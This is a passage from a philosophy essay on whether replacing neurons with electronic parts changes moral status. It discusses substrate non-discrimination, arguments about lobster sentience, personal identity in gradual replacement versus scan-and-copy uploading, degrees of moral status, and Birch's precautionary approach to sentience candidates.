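| Rational agency | No status | Full status | Full status | Full status, unless choosing requires experience |
| Human species | No status from this source | Full status | Full status | Full status while the body lives |
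| Social relations | Depends on people's ties to it | Status as before | Status as before, if ties last | Status as before, if ties last |

Replacing the lobster's neuron changes none of its entries. Only the last column contains serious disagreement about what a replacement does.

### Same function, same experience

Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed a principle about such cases. Yudkowsky, whose mailing-list post had treated the lobster work as the start of an upload, wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the ethics of machines with minds. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they hold that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, a difference in substrate alone makes no difference to their moral status. Writing *F* for a being's functioning, *E* for its experience and *S* for its status, the principle covers beings *a* and *b* that differ only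 in substrate:

$$F(a)=F(b)\ \text{ and }\ E(a)=E(b)\ \Rightarrow\ S(a)=S(b)$$

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials. It calls this the principle of substrate non-discrimination and compares rejecting it to racism. The comparison is persuasive because the principle already assumes equal experience. Someone who rejects it has to explain why one being's agony matters less than another's when the two feel exactly the same.

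The same assumption limits what the principle can settle. If a surgeon replaces a whole brain with exact substitutes, *F* stays the same by stipulation, but theories of consciousness differ on whether *E* does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that their principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious. Seth could accept the principle and still deny moral status to a silicon brain, arguing that it would have no experiences.

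The species account conflicts with the principle. A human newborn and a silicon duplicate with the same abilities and experiences would both be unable to reason or plan yet, so neither would have full moral status through sophisticated capacities. Under the species account, the newborn would still have full status because she is human, but the duplicate would not.

Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. One is Warren's view that relationships can raise status. This is hardly an exception, because two beings with different relationships do not differ only in substrate. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* allows for this view by proposing that psychological and social properties both matter directly, and that architecture matters only through its effect on them. The other is the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that a severely impaired human has a higher status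 than an animal with similar faculties, because the human could easily have had typical ones. On that view, if a faulty device damaged a patient's mind, she might keep some of her earlier status.

### Three attempts to repair the argument

The argument from cheap parts might be stronger if it did not rely on a stomach neuron. A defender could restrict it to parts on which experience depends, such as the upper brain stem or large areas of cortex. Its first step would then require a replacement that nobody has carried out, but suppose somebody did. If the creature's experience continued, the device would be doing whatever the tissue had done for experience, and the creature would still be sentient. If its experience stopped while everything else carried on, the tissue must have contributed something the device did not, so the creature had experiences before the operation. Neither result would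 show that the creature never felt anything. To conclude that, the defender would have to add that no part electronics can replace ever contributes to experience, which begs the question.

Replacing all the parts at once gives a better argument:

1. An electronic copy does everything the lobster does, part for part.
2. The copy has no experiences.
3. Two systems that function alike, part for part, have the same experiences.
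4. So the lobster has no experiences.

The conclusion follows, but it is hard to find anyone with good reason to accept both steps 2 and 3. Step 3 is Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Those who accept it must say that an electronic copy of a human would be conscious, so they cannot accept step 2 just because the lobster's copy is electronic. Those who accept step 2 because they think only living tissue can feel must reject step 3. A defender of the argument needs another reason to think that the lobster's copy feels nothing, and the obvious one is that the copy is too simple.

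A third version therefore relies on simplicity instead of price, claiming that experience requires a certain complexity that a lobster's nervous system lacks. This claim does not beg the question, and evidence could in principle support it. Its defender would need a measure of complexity, a reason to think experience requires a particular amount, and a measurement of the whole brain.

The San Diego circuit supplies none of these. It models one neuron with four variables. At four variables per neuron, a lobster's 100,000 neurons would have 400,000 variables and the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would have 344 billion, not counting the connections between them. Detailed models of a single cortical neuron use far more than four variables, but even these totals show that a system made of simple parts can be complex.

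How much consciousness moral status requires is also in dispute. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, read literally, allow extremely simple systems to be conscious to some degree, but they think a significant degree of consciousness requires significant complexity. Even a lobster with very little conscious experience might be able to suffer a little, which would be enough for some moral status on Singer's account.

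The lobster's simplicity is a better argument against its being a person, since having a life story requires fairly complex memory and planning, but hardly anyone thought lobsters were persons.

### The same status, another person

The being that wakes up after a complete replacement might have full moral status and still not be the original patient. If the operation killed her and produced someone new, the newcomer could have every right she had. Her relatives might grieve for her and also have a duty not to hurt the newcomer.

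In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit doubted that the question of who wakes up must have an answer. He imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace anything from none to all of a person's cells with duplicates. With no cells replaced, the original person is plainly there, but no particular percentage looks like the point at which she would stop existing. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "Is it still me?" can be empty, meaning that once someone knows everything that happened, there is no further fact to discover. He also argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, not identity. Relation R consists of the links of memory, intention and character that connect a person's mental life at different times.

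Many people would accept gradual replacement but regard scanning a brain, destroying it and building a copy as death. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that both methods preserve the person or neither does. They suppose that both produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and compare each method with an operation that replaces every neuron simultaneously.

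Scanning and copying may put the new brain on the other side of a room, while instant replacement leaves it in the skull. Wiley and Koene reply that each artificial neuron is still about 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the one it replaces, and that these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain. The sum is correct but proves little, because no single neuron is displaced that far. They argue more convincingly that there seems to be no particular distance at which a person would stop surviving.

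Wiley and Koene treat speed in the same way. Replacing the neurons over 100 days would mean exchanging about 10,000 a second, and doing it in one day would mean about a million a second. If the slow operation preserves the person and the instant one does not, then either the person dies at some exact speed or survives to a lesser degree the faster the replacement is. Wiley and Koene find both options implausible when the finished brains are identical, and think it simpler to suppose that speed makes no difference.

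In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber replies that speed matters to whether an ordinary object survives having its parts replaced. A car survives if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but replacing them all in one day produces a different car. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A new part needs time to become incorporated into the object, and until then its effects do not count as the object's.

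Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, each of which takes three units of time to become incorporated. If *r* parts are replaced in each unit, then once the process is under way about 3*r* parts are still new, and the share of the next state that the object itself causes is

$$I(r)=\frac{100-3r}{100}$$

This is 97 per cent for one part per unit, 85 per cent for five and 70 per cent for ten. If all 100 parts change at once, it is zero. On this model, gradual replacement turns one brain into silicon, while instant replacement and copying destroy it and put another in its place.

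The figure of three units is invented, and Weber gives no way to measure how long a chip would take to become part of a brain. A defender of copying can also say that the old brain does cause the new one's states, because the engineers copied them from it. Weber would answer that this is one object affecting another. Whether that is enough depends on what a person needs to survive. On what Weber calls the narrow mental view, she needs the same continuing brain, so copying kills her. On the wide view, any causal process that continues her mental life is enough, so she can survive being copied. Weber concedes that the narrow view is open to dispute, and that somewhere between slow and instant replacement there must be either a sharp boundary or cases where it is indeterminate whether she survives. The same problem arises for cars and trees, though people find it much harder to accept about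 themselves.

Conversely, a person could survive the replacement of her whole brain but lose her moral status. Some philosophers think that a person is a living organism and continues to exist as long as the organism does. If they are right, she could survive even if the device that replaced her brain had no experiences. On the sentience account, she would then no longer be a moral patient.

### Degrees of status

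On Mogensen's account, it is indeterminate whether a patient halfway through a gradual replacement still has experiences. If moral status depends on sentience alone, it is also indeterminate whether she has moral status. This is different from having half the moral status of an ordinary person.

Moral status might come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which there is a very strong reason not to kill a human adult, a weaker one not to kill a dog and a very weak one not to kill a fish. On another view, animals of lower status have fewer protections, so it might be wrong to hurt a chicken but not to kill it painlessly.

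If moral status rises steadily with a capacity such as intelligence, then cleverer people have a stronger right to life, and a patient whose chips improved her reasoning would have higher moral status than her neighbours. Most people find this unacceptable. The alternative is a threshold above which everyone has equal status. But *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and cognitive capacities also come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much is enough as well as why they matter. For sentience, a low threshold is easier to defend than a high one, because even a creature with few feelings has an interest in avoiding bad ones.

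Consciousness might come in degrees too. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the question of whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, a partly electronic patient's severe pain might be less conscious, and so matter less, than equally intense pain in someone else. Nobody knows how to test this, so the possibility would be a poor reason to withhold painkillers.

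### Acting without an answer

Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led the UK review of lobster sentience, has proposed a way to make decisions before anyone settles these questions. His book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) begins with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she reported she had been frightened and in pain.

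Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. Anyone whose decisions could make a candidate suffer has a duty to consider what precautions would be proportionate to the risk. Birch suggests that citizens' panels should judge proportionality by asking whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

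Lobsters are candidates on this approach, including the spiny lobsters that the San Diego team used. Birch considers it proportionate to ban boiling them alive without stunning them first. A system can be a candidate even if part of it is electronic. Birch proposes that lab-grown human brain tissue should count as a candidate if it has a working brain stem, or an artificial equivalent, that produces cycles of sleep and waking. A person with a whole electronic brain would presumably qualify too, since serious theories imply that her brain's organization is enough for experience. The hybrid stomach circuit in its dish would not qualify, because nothing about its rhythm suggests feeling.

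Critics can object that Birch's approach protects too much. Birch counts adult insects as candidates, while Muehlhauser judged them unlikely to be conscious. The two judgments are compatible, since an unlikely possibility may still be realistic, but they show how low the bar is. Protecting every candidate could be expensive for farmers and researchers, and the money might have helped creatures that certainly suffer. Birch can reply that being a candidate only creates a duty to consider precautions, and that a panel may reject any that cost too much. This answers much of the objection, but it leaves the decision to the panel, and a panel that cared little about insects could do almost nothing. Others think the approach protects too little. Lane and Clayton (2026) argue in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* that legal protection should cover more aspects of an animal's experience than pain.

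Precautions are much easier to take for a person with an electronic brain. Her family, doctors and employers would mostly have to go on treating her as they did before. Preventing pain during surgery would need new engineering, because ordinary anaesthetics act on living neurons and might have no effect on chips. A surgeon would need another way to make sure that she felt nothing.
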